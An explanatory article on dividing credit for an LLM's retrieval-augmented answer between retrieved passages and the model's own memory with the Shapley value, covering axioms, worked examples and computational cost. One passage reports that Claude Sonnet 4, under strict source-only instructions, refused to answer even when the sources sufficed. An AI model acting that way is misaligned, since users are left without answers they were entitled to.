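# Dividing credit for an LLM's answer between retrieved passages and the model's own memory with the Shapley value

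## Retrieval, model memory and the Shapley value

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It writes its answers one token at a time. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system first fetches passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model's answer can draw on both these passages and its memory, meaning what it learned in training. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among the parties who produced it, is one way to divide credit for the answer. Researchers apply it to retrieval in conflicting ways, largely because they disagree about how to account for memory.

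*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) gave the technique its name. It combined "parametric memory", the knowledge held in a trained model's numerical weights, with a "non-parametric memory" of retrieved text, and showed that replacing the text could update the system's knowledge as the world changed. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used a simpler method that left the model unchanged and added text from Wikipedia to the question, which significantly raised the accuracy of smaller models. The purpose is much the same in *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026), which describes retrieval as helping with facts beyond the training data but requiring more storage, and more computing when the model answers.

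*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) uses the example of df.append(), a command that adds rows to a table in pandas, a Python library for data analysis. If a programmer asks whether the command works in version 1 of pandas, a passage from the documentation gives the answer, which is yes. A model that had not seen pandas in training would have to take this from the passage, while a model trained on a lot of Python code could answer yes without it. In many cases either source is enough, so the answer would be the same if one of them were missing.

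### Why divide the credit

In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) want to know which documents shaped an answer so that developers can find the irrelevant or misleading ones and improve the search step. Knowing the sources can also help check an answer. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sources that led to it do not also support it. They found that showing a model those sources greatly improved its ability to verify its own statements. The same method can expose text that an attacker has planted in the prompt to control the answer.

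The third reason to divide credit is to pay publishers. Search engines used to send readers to publishers' sites, where advertising paid for the content, but engines that answer directly send fewer. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) cites an estimate by Seer Interactive that, as of September 2025, click-through rates to unpaid results were 62% lower when Google's AI Overviews appeared than when they did not. Patel and colleagues want to compensate publishers according to what their texts contribute to the answers. This is the most demanding use of credit, because dividing a fixed sum requires shares that add up to it, whereas a rough ranking is enough to find a bad document.

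### Causing an answer and supporting it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates two meanings of "attribution" in this literature. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement, and the same sources would support it whichever model wrote it. Contributive attribution finds sources that caused the model to write the statement. Worledge and colleagues were considering training documents, so their test compares the model with one trained without the document in question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the prompt, where the comparison takes far less compute because it only requires deleting a passage and running the same model again.

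If a model misreads a passage and writes something false, that passage caused the statement even though no passage supports it. A passage can also support a statement that the model would have made without it.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often that opposite case occurs. They took a fact, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false value, and asked again. They attributed the claim to the passages if the model now gave the false value, and to memory if it repeated the original. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the test could classify came from memory. This share depends on how far the false date is from the true one. For one 14-billion-parameter model, it was 8.5% with a shift of two to five years and 17.6% with a shift of more than a century. In the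 four larger models, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory still had a citation to a passage. A standard automatic check of whether the passages support a claim did no better than chance at distinguishing claims that came from memory from those that came from the passages.

This experiment makes the passage and the model's memory contradict each other and records which one the model's answer follows. It cannot measure how much each contributed when they agree, as they do in the pandas example. Measuring that requires a rule that can give part of the credit to each source.

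### Players, coalitions and scores

Cooperative game theory represents a joint undertaking with a set of players, N, and a function, v, that assigns a number to every group of players, called a coalition. Game theorists call v the "characteristic function", and many machine-learning researchers call it the "utility"; "score function" is a plainer term. In the simplest application to retrieval, the players are the passages, and v(S) is the model's score when its prompt contains only the passages in coalition S.

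There are several ways to choose the score. Nematov and colleagues keep the original answer fixed and measure how probable the model finds it with fewer passages. If the answer consists of tokens y₁ to y_T and Q is the question, their score is

v(S) = log p(y₁ | Q, S) + log p(y₂ | y₁, Q, S) + … + log p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, Q, S).

Patel and colleagues describe another option, in which the model writes a new answer for each coalition and a second model grades it. The first score measures what caused this particular answer, while the second measures how good an answer the passages make possible. A passage that misled the model could receive a lot of credit under the first and lose credit under the second. The Shapley value divides whatever the score function measures, so a poor choice of function carries through to the credits.

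The score with no passage in the prompt, v(∅), is the closed-book score. Textbook games usually set it to zero, but it is seldom zero for a language model, because the model gives any answer some probability from memory alone. Subtracting v(∅) from every score restores the convention and, as Patel and colleagues point out, leaves every marginal contribution unchanged. A marginal contribution is the change in score when player i joins coalition S, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). It generally depends on which players are already in S. For example, the documentation page on df.append() adds a lot to the score when the prompt is empty, but very little when the prompt already contains a copy of it.

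### The Shapley value and its axioms

Lloyd Shapley's answer to this dependence, in the 1953 paper *A Value for n-Person Games*, was to average. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, put the definition in terms of orderings. Let the n players arrive one by one in a random order, with all n! orders equally likely, and write Pᵢ(π) for the players who arrive before player i in order π. The credit of player i is the average of its marginal contributions on arrival:

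φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) · Σ [v(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(π))], summed over all orders π.

These orders are used only for the calculation and are unrelated to the order of the passages in the prompt. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, illustrates the averaging with a parliament of 100 seats in which a law needs 51 votes to pass. One party holds 35 seats and five others hold 13 each. The large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only if it arrives third or fourth of the six. That happens in a third of the orders, so its value is 1/3, and each small party gets 2/15.

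Many orders put the same set of players before i, and collecting them gives the subset form:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S without i.

The fraction is the share of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, because those members can be arranged in |S|! ways and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways.

Shapley did not start from this formula. The 1953 paper laid down conditions that a fair division should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. In the version now usual there are four:

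1. Efficiency: the credits add up to the whole gain. Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅), which is simply v(N) when the closed-book score is zero.
2. Symmetry: players who contribute equally to every coalition receive equal credit. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
3. Null player: a player who never changes the score receives nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
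4. Additivity: the credit in the sum of two games is the sum of the credits in each. φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

Shapley's own list was shorter, with three axioms and the null-player condition included in efficiency, according to Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*.

Additivity is the least intuitive of the four axioms, but the log-probability score gives a natural example. The log-probability of a two-sentence answer is the log-probability of the first sentence plus that of the second given the first. Each sentence defines its own game over the same passages, and additivity requires that a passage's credit for the whole answer equal the sum of its credits for the two sentences. Serrano considers additivity the axiom with the least normative content, a mathematical property that keeps the solution simple to compute. Serrano also cites a 1985 theorem by H.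 P. Young, which shows that the Shapley value still follows when additivity and the null-player axiom are replaced by the requirement that a player's credit depend only on that player's own marginal contributions.

### Two passages, worked through

Suppose a prompt contains two passages, A and B, and the scores are v(∅) = 0, v(A) = 0.2, v(B) = 0.4 and v(AB) = 0.8. The passages can arrive in two orders.

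| | Credit to A | Credit to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A arrives first | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B arrives first | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value (average) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The last row shows the most common alternative, the leave-one-out score, which is the drop in score when only that player is removed. It is v(AB) − v(B) = 0.4 for A and v(AB) − v(A) = 0.6 for B. These sum to 1.0, although there is only 0.8 to divide.

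The excess comes from the interaction between the passages. Separately, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.4, for a total of 0.6, but together they reach 0.8. The extra 0.2 is their interaction, which appears only when both are present. Removing either passage removes all of it, so the leave-one-out method credits the full 0.2 to both A and B. The Shapley value gives each passage half, so A gets 0.2 + 0.1 and B gets 0.4 + 0.1. The axioms alone give the same numbers. We can split the game into one where the passages contribute 0.2 and 0.4 independently and another where only the pair contributes, adding 0.2. In the first game, each passage must receive what it contributes. In the second, symmetry and efficiency give each passage 0.1. By additivity, the Shapley value is the sum of the two results.

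Leave-one-out makes the opposite error when passages repeat each other, giving them too little credit. Suppose A and B are copies, and the score is 0.6 with either or both and 0 with neither. Removing one copy changes nothing, so both leave-one-out scores are zero, while the Shapley value gives each copy 0.3. Patel and colleagues object to leave-one-out because its scores need not sum to the total and because it undercredits redundant support.

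Leave-one-out identifies exactly which single passage's removal would lower the score most, and it needs only eleven scores for ten passages. The exact Shapley value needs a score for every coalition, which means 2ⁿ scores for n passages, or 1,024 for ten. Nematov and colleagues worked with ten documents per question, and each score required another call to the model.

### Where the approaches part

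The worked example left out the model's memory by setting v(∅) to zero. Suppose instead that the model scores 0.5 on the pandas question with an empty prompt and 0.8 with two passages. We could treat memory as the starting point and divide only the added 0.3 between the passages, or treat memory as another player and divide the full 0.8 among all three. The second option requires a score for the passages without the model's memory, which no ordinary run of the model supplies. With the first option, as Trinh and colleagues stress, a passage whose content the model already knows may score close to zero, but so may an irrelevant passage, and the reader cannot distinguish them by the score alone.

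The other question is how to handle interactions between sources, which are common in retrieved text. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls it unrealistic to treat the documents as independent, since documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap. The Shapley value divides the credit for each interaction equally among the players involved. Some researchers would rather report interactions separately, or divide credit by a rule that considers whether any group of sources receives too little. Nematov and colleagues keep the Shapley value for its practical merits but hold that interactions between documents invalidate its theoretical guarantees, a claim that depends on how "additivity" is defined.

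## First view: memory is the starting point and only the passages share credit

Researchers can't delete a model's memory as they can a passage and still have a working model, so memory takes part in every run, including the run with no passages. They therefore usually leave it out of the set of players. They take the closed-book score, v(∅), as the starting point and divide only the gain, v(N) − v(∅), among the passages.

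Every score in this calculation comes from an ordinary run of the model, with some passages in the prompt or none. The gain is also the part of the result people can act on. A developer can replace a passage without retraining the model, and a company that pays for a search step needs to know how much it improves the answers. Likewise, the company has no reason to pay a publisher for a page if the model would have answered equally well without it.

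Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) defend this starting point in *llmSHAP* by arguing that an empty string is still a valid input to a language model. They record the model's behavior on that input and use it as a reference point.

Suppose that passages A and B both contain the answer to a question. The model scores v(∅) = 0.4 from memory alone and v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 0.9 with either passage or both.

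| | Credit to A | Credit to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A arrives first | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B arrives first | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value (average) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The final score is 0.9, the passages share 0.5, and 0.4 remains undivided. What that 0.4 means depends partly on what the score measures.

### Scoring the original answer

To calculate their log-probability score, Nematov and colleagues feed the model the saved original answer one token at a time. The model therefore predicts each token given the original tokens before it, even where it would have written something else with fewer passages.

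Supplying the earlier tokens affects which tokens the credit comes from. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95 with a passage and 0.3 and 0.9 without it. The passage adds ln(0.9/0.3) ≈ 1.10 at the first token but only ln(0.95/0.9) ≈ 0.05 at the second, which is easy to predict once the first is supplied. In the pandas example, most of the credit would probably come from the word "yes", because the rest of the sentence is easy to predict after it, even without the passages.

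This score requires the model's token probabilities, so it does not work with a service that returns only text. It involves no random choices after the first answer, so a coalition's score should be the same each time. Memory enters through v(∅), the log-probability of the saved answer given the question alone. For one set of tests, Nematov and colleagues tried to keep remembered facts out by writing questions about fictional places and people that a model could answer only from the documents.

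*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* also keeps the original tokens fixed, but it scores each token by its probability rather than its log probability. It calculates credits separately for each answer token, then adds up each document's credits across tokens. For each token, the credits should sum to the model's output minus a baseline output. The paper calls this property "additivity", although it is the efficiency axiom measured from v(∅).

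Taking the logarithm of the probability can change which passage appears more important. If removing one passage lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.09, the loss is 0.81 in probability and about 2.3 in log-probability. If removing another lowers a different token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss is smaller in probability, at 0.0099, but larger in log-probability, at about 4.6.

### Grading or comparing new answers

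Patel and colleagues test their algorithm against exact Shapley values computed from graded answers. A judge model grades each coalition's new answer from 0 to 1, and the coalition's score is this grade minus the grade of an answer written with no sources. In their tests, the same model wrote and graded the answers, and the judge also received a reference answer when the dataset had one. This approach needs only the text of the answers, but it requires generating and grading a full answer for each coalition.

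The subtraction removes what the model achieves without sources, and the judge's instructions can also lower the grade for an answer from memory. Patel and colleagues told the judge to rely only on the sources supplied, not on its own knowledge, and a grade of 0 covers unsupported answers as well as incorrect ones. A correct answer from memory may therefore get a low grade because no source supports it, and the closed-book score then no longer measures what the model knows. In the two-passage example, suppose stricter instructions lower v(∅) from 0.4 to 0 and leave the other scores at 0.9. Each passage's credit rises from 0.25 to 0.45, although the passages and the model's knowledge have not changed.

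Instructions of this kind can also make a model too cautious. Patel and colleagues told models not to fill gaps in the sources from their own knowledge, and Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, applied this so strictly that it refused to answer even when the sources contained enough information. Such a refusal would take credit away from passages that deserved it.

Grades also depend on wording. Patel and colleagues give two answers to a question about the writer Connie May Fowler that mean the same to a human reader. The model wrote the first, with the phrase "was definitely a memoirist", from four relevant sources. It wrote the second, with the phrase "was a memoirist", after an irrelevant fifth source was added to the prompt. In all ten runs, the judge gave the first answer 0.3 and the second 1.0. In the Shapley formula, the irrelevant source would have a marginal contribution of 0.7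 to the coalition of the four relevant sources.

Naudot and colleagues compare answers instead of grading them. They save the model's answer to the full prompt, have it write a new answer for each coalition, and convert both texts into vectors with a small embedding model. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is close to 1 when the texts are similar in meaning. Their players were parts of a question rather than passages. The question listed a patient's symptoms, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini had to name the most likely disease. The same procedure would work for passages, and it also needs only text from the model.

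With this score, a model that gives the same answer from memory has a closed-book score of 1, which leaves no credit to divide among the passages. But a closed-book answer of "no, df.append() does not work in version 1" contradicts the correct answer while sharing most of its words, so its similarity score could also be high. Nematov and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare their models' answers with reference answers, and concluded that it can mislead about factual accuracy because it conflicted with a judge model's verdicts.

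### When the same coalition gets different scores

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a new answer for the same coalition may get a different score. Naudot and colleagues examined how this affects three of the axioms (efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition) and found that only efficiency fails.

The reason is visible with two passages, whose credits are:

φ_A = ½[v(A) − v(∅)] + ½[v(AB) − v(B)]

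φ_B = ½[v(B) − v(∅)] + ½[v(AB) − v(A)]

When we add these lines, v(A) and v(B) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave v(AB) − v(∅), as efficiency requires. With more passages, the values of all coalitions between the empty set and the full set cancel in the same way. But this works only if v(A) is the same number in both lines. A program that reruns the model each time v(A) appears in the formula will usually get two different numbers.

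Suppose v(A) comes out as 0.95 the first time and 0.85 the second, while the other scores stay the same. Then φ_A = ½(0.95 − 0.4) + ½(0.9 − 0.9) = 0.275, and φ_B = ½(0.9 − 0.4) + ½(0.9 − 0.85) = 0.275. The credits add up to 0.55, although there is only 0.5 to divide. The extra 0.05 is half the difference between the two values of v(A). Such errors average out to zero over many repetitions, but a company that pays publishers has to divide the total from a single calculation.

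Naudot and colleagues restore efficiency by caching the first score obtained for each coalition and reusing it wherever that coalition appears. The stored scores form a fixed game, so Shapley's proof applies and the credits add up to exactly v(N) − v(∅). But cached scores can make the model seem less random than it is in use. Averaging several answers per coalition reduces the noise, but it does not restore efficiency if the program computes a new average each time. Caching one average per coalition would reduce the noise and restore efficiency.

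The null-player condition guarantees zero credit only to a passage that never changes the measured score. When answers are random, even an irrelevant passage is likely to change the score slightly. Patel and colleagues found that several methods gave tiny credits to irrelevant sources even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove the randomness. For every method except their own, they therefore set credits below 0.05 to zero and rescaled the rest.

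### The cost of scoring every coalition

Caching also limits the number of runs to one per coalition. Without it, the formula needs two runs for each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions that exclude a given passage, or n · 2ⁿ runs for all n passages.

| Passages | Coalitions (2ⁿ) | Runs without caching (n · 2ⁿ) | Ten sampled coalitions per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 384 | 60 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 100 |
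| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 | 200 |

Researchers have therefore kept exact calculations small. Patel and colleagues used six sources per question, and Nematov and colleagues used ten. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment* gives six documents as an example of a feasible number. For larger sets, it samples ten coalitions per document, as in the last column. Nematov and colleagues also tested how well samples of 32, 64 and 100 of the 1,024 coalitions could reproduce their exact values.

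The simplest way to sample is to draw random orders of the passages and average the marginal contributions. Another method, KernelSHAP, fits a linear surrogate to the sampled scores. It predicts a coalition's score as a constant plus one weight for each passage present, and the fit counts very small and very large coalitions most heavily. If the surrogate is fitted to all 2ⁿ coalitions, with the constant fixed at v(∅) and the full set's score matched exactly, its weights are the Shapley values. This form suits the first view well, since the constant is the score from memory alone and each weight is the change from that score credited to a passage.

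A small sample makes the fitted weights noisy. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment* reduces the noise by fitting the surrogate 200 times to different subsets of the same sampled coalitions and averaging the results. In tests with five documents, the averaged weights were significantly closer to the exact values than those from a single fit. The method needs no extra runs of the model, and for questions with ten documents, writing and attributing an answer took 27.7 seconds on average, compared with 27.1 seconds for ordinary KernelSHAP.

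Naudot and colleagues save runs by calculating Shapley values within a small window that slides along the list of players, while players outside the window stay in the prompt. With ten players and a window of three, there are eight windows of eight coalitions each, or 64 runs instead of 1,024. But the credits no longer satisfy efficiency or symmetry, because each player's credit depends on which others happen to be next to it in the list.

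An earlier method, *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023), speeds up the calculation for prompts of thousands of tokens. It calculates credit for whole documents first, then for sentences in the documents that pass a threshold, and finally for words in the highest-scoring sentences. It also saves time because many coalitions lead to the same answer. It stores the answers it has already seen and checks in a single step whether the model would produce one of them. The model writes a new answer token by token only if that check fails.

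Enouen and colleagues tested this on T5, a family of Google language models. With ten documents and 100 random orders, the standard calculation took 12 to 20 hours per question on one graphics processor, and their method took about an hour or less. For a T5 variant that encodes each document separately, encoding the documents once and reusing the results cut the time to compute document-level credit from several minutes to under ten seconds.

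Their score treats the parts of the prompt as voters who elect an answer. It counts how much each part raises the probability of a generated answer and ignores any reduction. This avoids needing the probability of every possible answer, but the credits may not add up to v(N) − v(∅). If one passage raises an answer's probability by 0.3 and the next lowers it by 0.1, the total gain is 0.2, but the score counts 0.3.

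Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, avoid running the model for each coalition. They store every context token with a vector that represents the text just before it. To attribute a token in the answer, they find the stored tokens whose preceding text is most similar to the text before the answer token. A coalition of context tokens scores 1 if a vote among its nearest matches selects the right token, and 0 otherwise. This game is simple enough that they can compute exact Shapley values in time quadratic in the number of context tokens, but the method needs vectors from the model's internal states or from a separate embedding model.

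This score ignores the model's memory. A coalition with no matching tokens scores 0 even if the model could have produced the answer token unaided, so the context gets credit for facts the model may have recalled. The method is therefore closer to finding support for an answer than finding its cause, and the results fit that description. On QuoteSum, a dataset where people had marked the passage behind each short answer, it chose the right passage more than 91% of the time. Xiao and colleagues also tested causation on news summaries by removing the sentences with the most credit and measuring how far the summary's log-probability fell. With Llama 3, it fell by 1.01 for their method and by 1.38 for ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, which fits a linear surrogate to 64 runs of the model. With only eight runs, the fall for ContextCite was 0.88.

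Patel and colleagues' own algorithm, MaxShapley, scores each source once against each key point of the answer, so it also avoids running the model on every coalition.

### What the undivided 0.4 means

Researchers who subtract the closed-book score treat it as a baseline, not as credit earned by memory. Naudot and colleagues call it a reference point and interpret efficiency relative to it, and Patel and colleagues define their score as a gain over the case with no sources. In the two-passage example, the passages share 0.5 and the baseline is 0.4, but the method does not identify what produced that 0.4.

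The log-probability score supports this view. If 0.4 and 0.9 are probabilities, their natural logarithms are about −0.92 and −0.11. The passages still have a gain to share, now 0.81, but it makes no sense to credit memory with the closed-book score of −0.92, because zero on this scale means certainty, not a model that knows nothing. The claim that memory earned 0.4 out of 0.9, or 44%, therefore has no equivalent in log-probabilities.

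Even on a scale from 0 to 1, the closed-book score reflects more than remembered facts. A model with no stored facts about pandas might still give "yes" a probability of 0.5 because the question allows two answers. The score also depends on the prompt's instructions, which in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment* tell the model to answer from the retrieved documents. If those instructions remain when no documents are provided, the model may give a lower probability to an answer it has in memory, and v(∅) will understate that memory.

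The choice of zero point can still affect how much publishers are paid. Patel and colleagues suggest that a search company could divide a fixed budget in proportion to the credits. Raising v(∅) from 0.4 to 0.88 cuts each passage's credit from 0.25 to 0.01. If each answer has its own budget, A and B still receive half each, but if many answers share one budget, each passage's publisher earns a twenty-fifth as much from this answer.

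Starting from memory also determines how to divide credit for what memory and the passages achieve together. It has the same effect as counting only the orders in which memory is added before every passage. A passage that repeats information already in memory gets little credit, because memory has already raised the score. But if the two are useful only in combination, the passage gets all the credit. For example, suppose a passage states which version of pandas a program uses, and the model's memory contains the commands that version supports. The programmer needs both to find out whether df.append() will work, but the passage gets credit for the whole gain because it is added after memory.

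## Second view: memory is a player like the passages

In the two-passage example, passages A and B share 0.5 of a final score of 0.9. The other 0.4, which the model reaches from memory alone, is not credited to any player. A full account of where the answer came from has to include it, so the second view adds the model's memory, M, as a player. The credits of M, A and B then add up to 0.9.

This would help anyone comparing training with retrieval. For example, a company might license a publisher's pages for both and want to know which use contributes more to its answers.

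Treating memory as a player would also help with passages that repeat what the model already knows. Suppose the model scores 0.9 on the pandas question from memory, and adding the documentation page leaves the score at 0.9. If memory is only the starting point, the page gets no credit, just like a page about gardening. Suppose also that the same model without this one fact would score 0 with an empty prompt and 0.8 with the documentation page. If memory is a player, the page adds 0.8 when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, so its credit is the average, 0.4. Memory adds 0.9 when it is first and 0.1 when it is second, so its credit is 0.5. The gardening page still gets zero because it adds nothing in any order.

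Trinh and colleagues ask whether a passage's text contributes to a response and also whether the knowledge it carries does. On the pandas question, the text of the documentation page made no difference to this model, so the page got zero credit under the first view. The credit of 0.4 is an attempt to measure how much the knowledge in the page contributed.

No published method appears to treat a model's training memory as a player alongside retrieved passages, so this section analyzes how one would work. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) reviews applications of cooperative games to retrieved content, in which the players are source documents, passages, pieces of code and an AI agent's stored memories. One method has a "Memory Shapley value", but it applies to saved notes that the agent retrieves, which count as passages here. In other fields, a model can be a player.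 *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (2024) lists trained models among the accepted types of player, along with data features, single records and whole datasets.

*Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes close to a full division without using a Shapley value for memory. Lou and colleagues measure a model's confidence in the next word as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the word's probability. They count the confidence with only the question in the prompt as memorization, and the change when they add a premise as in-context reasoning. If the probability is 0.4 without the premise and 0.9 with it, memory gets −0.41 and the premise gets 2.60. Memory's share is negative because the measure is zero at a probability of 0.5 and negative below it. In a finer breakdown, they also assign some of the premise's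 effect to memory. For example, if the irrelevant sentence "John likes singing" changes the model's confidence about who Tina's father is, they call the change "chaotic memorization".

### The scores that ordinary runs cannot supply

A game with three players has eight coalitions. Ordinary runs of the model give scores for the four that include M: memory alone, memory with A, memory with B, and all three. The other four require the model to work without its memory, which no ordinary run does. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* identifies a similar limit for stored notes: no procedure that reads the log can separate the credit of two notes with the same retrieval history.

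Suppose for now that we could remove the fact from the model and change nothing else. Let w be the score function of this larger game. Without the fact, the model scores w(∅) = 0 when it has no passage and w(A) = w(B) = w(AB) = 0.8 when it can read the answer in one or both passages. With the fact, the scores are still w(M) = 0.4 and w(MA) = w(MB) = w(MAB) = 0.9. The three players can arrive in six orders.

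| Order of arrival | Added by M | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, A, B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| M, B, A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, M, B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A, B, M | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B, M, A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B, A, M | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value (average) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Memory gets 1.2/6 = 0.20 and each passage gets 2.1/6 = 0.35, compared with 0.25 per passage when memory was the starting point. Memory is worth 0.4 alone and a passage is worth 0.8 alone, but together they are worth only 0.9 because they overlap. Starting from memory gives memory all the credit for the overlap, while averaging over all six orders divides that credit.

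These credits depend heavily on the 0.8, which is the number that nobody can observe directly. Call it x. Memory arrives first in a third of the orders and adds 0.4. In the other two thirds it adds 0.9 − x. Its credit is therefore

φ_M = ⅓ · 0.4 + ⅔ · (0.9 − x) = (2.2 − 2x)/3,

and each passage gets half of the remainder, (0.5 + 2x)/6. If x is above 0.65, each passage gets more credit than memory. If x is below 0.65, memory gets more than either passage. The method used to measure x can therefore change which source comes out on top.

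### Ways to remove a fact from a model

The weights that store facts about pandas also store the ability to read English, follow instructions and draw conclusions. Lou and colleagues see no clear boundary between memorization and reasoning, because a model's reasoning logic is itself memorized. To measure x, we would have to remove the fact from the weights but keep everything the model needs to use a passage.

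The most direct method is to compare two models that differ only in whether their training data contained the fact. For a large model, this means repeating the training without certain documents, which takes too much computation to do for each question. Trinh and colleagues reduce the computation by training an existing model further on a set of cybersecurity documents and comparing it with the original. For one test, they keep only questions that the further-trained model answers correctly without any passage and the original gets wrong. This filter matters because the original may have learned some of the same facts elsewhere.

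In such a pair, the original model supplies the scores without M and the further-trained model supplies the scores with M. M's credit then covers every effect of the extra training, including familiarity with the vocabulary and any change in how the model uses passages, as well as the facts. It does not cover the far larger body of knowledge that both models share.

Models from different companies can form a pair too, if their training data end at different dates. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on forecasting questions about the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered that period, while GPT-5.1's ended in September 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On questions that neither model could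 have seen answered, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so it is unlikely that DeepSeek-V3.2 was simply the better forecaster. But this pair would be less suitable for dividing credit, because the two models may differ in how well they read a passage, and M would get the credit or blame for that difference as well.

Invented facts give a cleaner comparison. The TOFU benchmark consists of questions and answers about fictitious authors, so no model's original training data can have included them. Researchers can give a model a passage about one of these authors to measure w(A), then train it on the same fact and measure w(M) and w(MA). Nothing has to be removed from the model before measuring w(A), so its reading ability stays intact. The drawback is that a few rounds of training on a made-up biography may not produce the same kind of memory as a real fact about df.append(),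 which a model may have seen in thousands of programs and connected with much else about pandas. Using this method to divide the credit for a particular answer about pandas would mean assuming that the two kinds of memory are the same.

Unlearning starts from a model that already knows the fact and changes its weights so that it stops producing that fact, without full retraining. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested whether a model can still use forgotten information when the prompt supplies it, which is what w(A) has to measure. They trained two models on TOFU's fictitious authors, then applied six unlearning methods and asked the models about the forgotten authors with the correct answer in the prompt.

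All six methods damaged this ability. On Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, performance with the answer in the prompt fell by 15.5% to 100%. In one example, the passage stated how an author used Kuwait in French-language writing, but after unlearning with five of the six methods, the model still could not answer correctly. With a method called RMU, it repeated a meaningless syllable. RMU was the strongest method overall by the usual tests, which measure whether the model has stopped giving the forgotten answers and still answers other questions well.

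If this happened in the two-passage example, x would fall close to zero and memory's credit would rise from 0.20 to about 0.73. Most of the increase would be credit for reading the passage, because the unlearning would have damaged that ability along with the fact.

Peng and colleagues repaired the damage by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the unlearned model for answering as the original model does when the passage is in the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores with the passage rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, while forgetting remained about as effective. The repair makes the model more usable but creates a problem for dividing credit. The original model still knows the fact, and w(MA) measures its answers with the passage. Training the unlearned model to match those answers therefore pushes x toward 0.9,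 whatever a model that had never learned the fact would have scored. With x = 0.9, memory gets 0.13 and each passage gets 0.38.

The opposite risk is that unlearning hides knowledge instead of removing it. Peng and colleagues cite research suggesting that this may happen, and that hints in the prompt can bring the knowledge back. A passage that only hints at the answer might then restore the memory and get credit for what the memory supplied.

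Another approach is to disable the parts of the network that hold the fact, but this works only if those parts can be found. Earlier researchers had assumed that the MLP layers hold most of a model's knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that removing most of the neurons in those layers did not significantly change the model's predictions. Augenstein's group suspects that the attention weights, which control how the model combines information from different tokens, also store knowledge.

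If disabling neurons leaves the answer unchanged, M looks like a null player. In the example, w(∅) would equal w(M) at 0.4, each passage would bring the score to 0.9 with or without M, and memory would get no credit. This lack of credit would only mean the experiment had failed to remove the memory. Augenstein also cites evidence that editing one fact in the weights can alter others and erase rarer knowledge, so a stronger intervention may remove too much.

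The simplest method is to tell the model to ignore its memory. This needs no access to the weights and doesn't impair the model's reading ability, but the remembered facts stay in the model. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested instructions to answer as if the model's knowledge ended at an earlier date. On questions that asked directly about a later fact, three models changed their answers as instructed about 82.5% of the time. When the later event affected the answer but wasn't mentioned in the question, they did so only about 19.2% of the time. For example, a model told to answer as if its knowledge ended in 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, but it may still answer 2021 because its training data covers the pandemic.

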